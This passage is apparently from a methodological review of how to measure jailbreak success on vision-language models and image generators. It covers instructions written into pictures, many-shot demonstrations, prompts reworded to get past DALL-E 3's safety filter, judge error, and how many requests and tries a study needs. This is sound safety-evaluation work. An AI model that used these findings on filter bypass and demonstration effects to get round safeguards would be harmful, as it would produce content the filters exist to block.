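Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a picture. The rate was 34.8% without one. Blank, noisy and nature pictures raised it by 0.7 to 2.2 points, while pictures related to the request raised it by 8.5 to 13.0 points. Blank pictures are therefore a weak control for examples with relevant pictures. The refusals in the table above are a better control because they keep the same pictures.

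Instructions written inside a picture succeeded less often than plain text, 40.6% of the time against 50.7%. Models misunderstood 4.1% of the prompts with written-in instructions, so the researchers also calculated a rate that leaves such cases out:

successful attacks / (all prompts − misunderstood prompts).

This only changed the rates to 42.3% and 50.9%, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The same correction would be useful for eight-shot prompts, where a model might lose track of the final request instead of refusing it.

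### Changing one property at a time

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, varying the accompanying picture but not the instruction. Before querying the models, they measured properties of each picture, such as its file size and its similarity to the request. They attributed an effect to a property only if no other measured property had changed.

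Only one comparison met this standard and showed a clear effect. It used composite pictures with scenes made to match each request. The researchers swapped the scenes between requests, which removed the match but kept the style, level of detail and number of scenes the same. The attack success rate fell by 11.9 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and did not change significantly on the other four models.

A shot-count curve can't isolate the effect of the number of examples if each added example also brings another altered picture, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A test using composite pictures had the same weakness. The attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B rose by 46 percentage points as the number of tiles grew from one to twelve, but the harmful text was in the last three tiles, so only the twelve-tile version showed it. When the researchers kept the harmful text visible and used one, three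 or nine different distracting pictures, the rate stayed between 45% and 46%.

An image's padding may affect the measured success rate. Two versions of one composite image that differed mainly in padding had success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma. Researchers should therefore build every set of prompts with the same code.

### Getting past a filter and producing harm

With image generators, researchers can count the requests that get through or the pictures that turn out to be harmful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, counted both. Their bypass rate is the share of harmful prompts that get past a system's safety filter, and their harmful-content rate is the share of outputs that a judge marks as harmful. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, an older text-to-image model, had these rates:

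| Type of prompt | Bypass rate | Harmful-content rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 50.3% | 12.2% |
| Requests reworded to seem innocent | 94.7% | 10.6% |
| Requests optimised to get past filters | 73.3% | 18.6% |

Rewording nearly doubled the bypass rate, but the harmful-content rate fell slightly. If both rates are shares of all prompts, as the figures suggest, about 24% of the pictures from plain requests were harmful, compared with 11% of those from reworded ones. The rewording probably removed some of the harmful content along with the warning signs. Counting only rejections would have made the reworded prompts look by far the most dangerous.

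A model that refuses less often does not always give more harmful written answers. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) separates refusals, misunderstandings, partial answers and full compliance. In one attack based on riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 37.9% of the text versions and 25.8% of the picture versions. Yet it fully complied with 22.2% of the text versions and only 5.4% of the picture versions, because it misunderstood most of the pictures. Demonstrations could also reduce refusals without making the answers more useful to an attacker.

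Commercial services can also block a request before the model answers. When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used pictures that contained noise, the service behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned no usable reply to any of the 313 requests, so the attack success rate of zero doesn't measure the model's behavior. The service blocked 4.2% of requests with unrelated pictures and 41.5% of those with matching ones. Matching pictures had a lower attack success rate than unrelated ones over all requests (22% against 32%), but a higher rate among the requests that got through (about 38% against 33%). Neither comparison isolates the pictures' effect on the model, because a different set of requests got through in each case. Studies should therefore report blocked requests separately at each shot count.

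### Changes too small for the success rate to show

A model can become more likely to give a harmful answer without giving one. In the two-mode theory of Zhang and colleagues, each example adds to the log-odds of the harmful mode, and a small addition changes the mode's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the amount added. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability by about 2.5 percentage points but a 1% probability by only about 0.1. A test with 500 requests would almost certainly miss the smaller change.

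The likelihood of a prewritten harmful answer, the quantity behind the power law for text-only models, can reveal such a change. Measuring it requires the model's weights or a service that reports token probabilities. Because examples also teach the model a format, it helps to subtract the figure for a refusal in the same format:

log P(harmful answer) − log P(refusal).

The likelihood of a harmful answer is an early warning and can't replace the success rate, since it rose in some text-only models while they kept refusing. Zhang and colleagues did not report likelihoods, so it is unknown how early likelihoods change in vision-language models. Another continuous measure is the drift in internal representations that Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported in text-only models.

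Graded scores from a judge are a simpler check that works on closed models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as a successful attack. For one attack on GPT-4o, none of the 312 scored replies counted as a success, and the highest score was 0.011, so these were firm refusals rather than near misses.

### How judge error bends the curve

Suppose that a judge correctly flags a share t of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies is a, the measured rate will on average be

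measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful replies half the time. A judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's replies, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 60% and 46%. The judge must catch 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flag 30% of its harmless ones to produce the 60% rate. For the second system, the figures are 76% and 16%. Two measured rates may therefore not be comparable even if the judge has the same overall accuracy on both systems.

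The same formula applies at each shot count. If t is 90% and f is 10% at every shot count, a true rise of 30 points is measured as 24 points. Every change is multiplied by t − f, here 0.8, so the measured curve is flatter but has the same shape.

Labeling error that varies with shot count can create a false trend. Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe at every shot count, and 90% of those are correctly labeled unsafe. If the share of safe outputs mislabeled as unsafe rises from 5% with no examples to 15% with eight, the measured unsafe rate rises from 22% to 30%, although the model is no less safe.

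This could easily happen, because models tend to copy the style of their examples and judges can be sensitive to style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

The measured accuracy of model judges varies a lot. In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues found that attack success rates based on GPT-5's judgments and those based on human experts' judgments were within 0.3 points of each other. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a human annotator on 80.0% of 250 replies. They deliberately included many borderline replies, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical sample.

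They also checked each experimental condition separately, and agreement ranged from 75.9% to 84.1%. Using the human's labels would have raised the attack success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another, but would not have reversed their main findings. The choice of automated judge mattered more. Two judges gave rates about 2 points apart in one condition and 18 points apart in another, so switching judges could change the measured difference between those conditions by 16 points or more. A study of shot count needs the same kind of check at each shot count, done by people who don't know which prompt produced each reply.

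Altered pictures can also mislead a judge that sees them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to unsafe pictures made judges built on 7-billion-parameter models score them as much safer. GPT-5's scores moved by less than one point out of 100, but that test measured picture quality, not safety. When the output is text, researchers can avoid the problem by showing the judge the original picture or none at all.

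### Which requests, and how many tries?

Some collections of prohibited requests contain fairly innocent ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Like the milder scenarios in *MM-SafetyBench*, such requests can raise the zero-shot rate, which leaves less room for demonstrations to increase it.

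The number of tries per request must also stay the same. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If tries are independent, an increase in a harmful request's success rate from 2% to 5% per try raises the chance of at least one success in 50 tries from 64% to 92%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with very random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A study that allowed several tries with eight examples but only one try with none would find a large effect even if the examples did nothing.

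### How many requests are enough?

If a test uses n independent requests and the true rate is p, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

When the rate of unsafe outputs is near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 requests and 2.2 points with 500. The difference between two separately measured rates has a larger standard error, about 7 points with 100 requests per rate and 3 points with 500.

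For example, on Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured rates of 57.7% with eight examples and 65.0% with twelve, a difference of 7.3 points. If each rate came from a separate set of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 21 points, so the data would be consistent with no increase. With 500 requests each, it would run from about 1 to 13 points.

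Using the same requests at both shot counts usually gives a more precise estimate of the change in the harmful-reply rate. Suppose that going from eight to twelve examples turns eight out of 100 replies from harmless to harmful and one from harmful to harmless. The rate rises by 7 points with a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 7 points if each shot count used different requests. Precision improves less when many replies change in both directions.

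Replies also vary by chance. When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues ran the same prompts on Gemma-3-4B more than once, two replies to the same prompt got different verdicts about 10% to 12% of the time. With one reply per prompt, one change to a picture seemed to raise the attack success rate by 7 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.003. With three replies per prompt, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They calculate that a test with 313 paired requests could reliably detect differences of about 6 to 10 points, and that 830 would be needed to be confident of detecting a 6-point difference.

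### Why more requests don't make up for too few examples

A test with thousands of requests can still be imprecise if the same eight demonstrations precede all of them. The result may depend on those particular examples, and adding requests won't show how much. If the rate of unsafe outputs varies between sets of demonstrations with standard deviation s, averaging over m sets leaves a standard error of s/√m from the choice of examples alone.

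In the leg-counting test, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across ten demonstration sets. If attack success varied as much, the choice of examples would contribute a standard error of 14.6 points with one set, 4.6 with ten and 2.1 with fifty. Using fifty sets need not require more model calls than using one, because researchers can divide the same requests among them.

Evaluators should vary the order of the examples, since the last one before the request often has the most influence. The four-shot prompt should keep the two examples from the two-shot prompt and add two more. Otherwise, the difference between the two rates of unsafe outputs will reflect which examples were used as well as how many.

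### A minimal test for vision-language models

A minimal study could use 500 requests that clearly break a stated policy, paired with unaltered pictures. It would measure the attack success rate with no examples and with one, two, four and eight harmful examples. Three more conditions would replace the eight harmful examples with refusals, ordinary help or neutral filler. Every request would appear in all eight conditions.

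Each of the fifty sets of demonstrations would serve ten requests. Three replies per prompt would bring the total to 500 × 8 × 3 = 12,000 replies per model, fewer than the 16,320 in *MMJailBench*. The judge would see the request and the reply but not the demonstrations, and people would check a sample from every condition. The study would report refusals, blocked requests, misunderstandings and harmful answers separately. For open models, it would also report likelihoods.

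The main result would be the difference in the rate of unsafe outputs between prompts with eight harmful examples and prompts with eight items of neutral filler, with an uncertainty estimate that accounts for variation across both requests and demonstration sets. A smaller set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether any of the conditions also changes over-refusal. Replacing the pictures in the examples with written captions would show what the pictures contribute.

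### A minimal test for image generators

A standard text-to-image model can provide only the zero-shot rate, so the full comparison needs a unified model. The conditions can stay the same, except that an example refusal would have text instead of a picture.

The study should test two kinds of final request separately. If the request is prohibited in itself, the zero-shot rate of unsafe outputs is a fair baseline. If the examples supply the prohibited part, as they supply the car in the pink car task, the right baseline is the rate for a written request that describes the whole picture.

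Researchers should sort each output into one of five groups: blocked by a filter, refused in words, failed to match the request, harmless, or harmful. Where possible, they should run the generator with and without its filters, because examples may affect the generator and the filters differently. They should also give the model harmless drawing tasks of similar difficulty at every shot count. If it gets worse at these tasks too, a fall in harmful pictures may reflect a loss of ability rather than greater safety.
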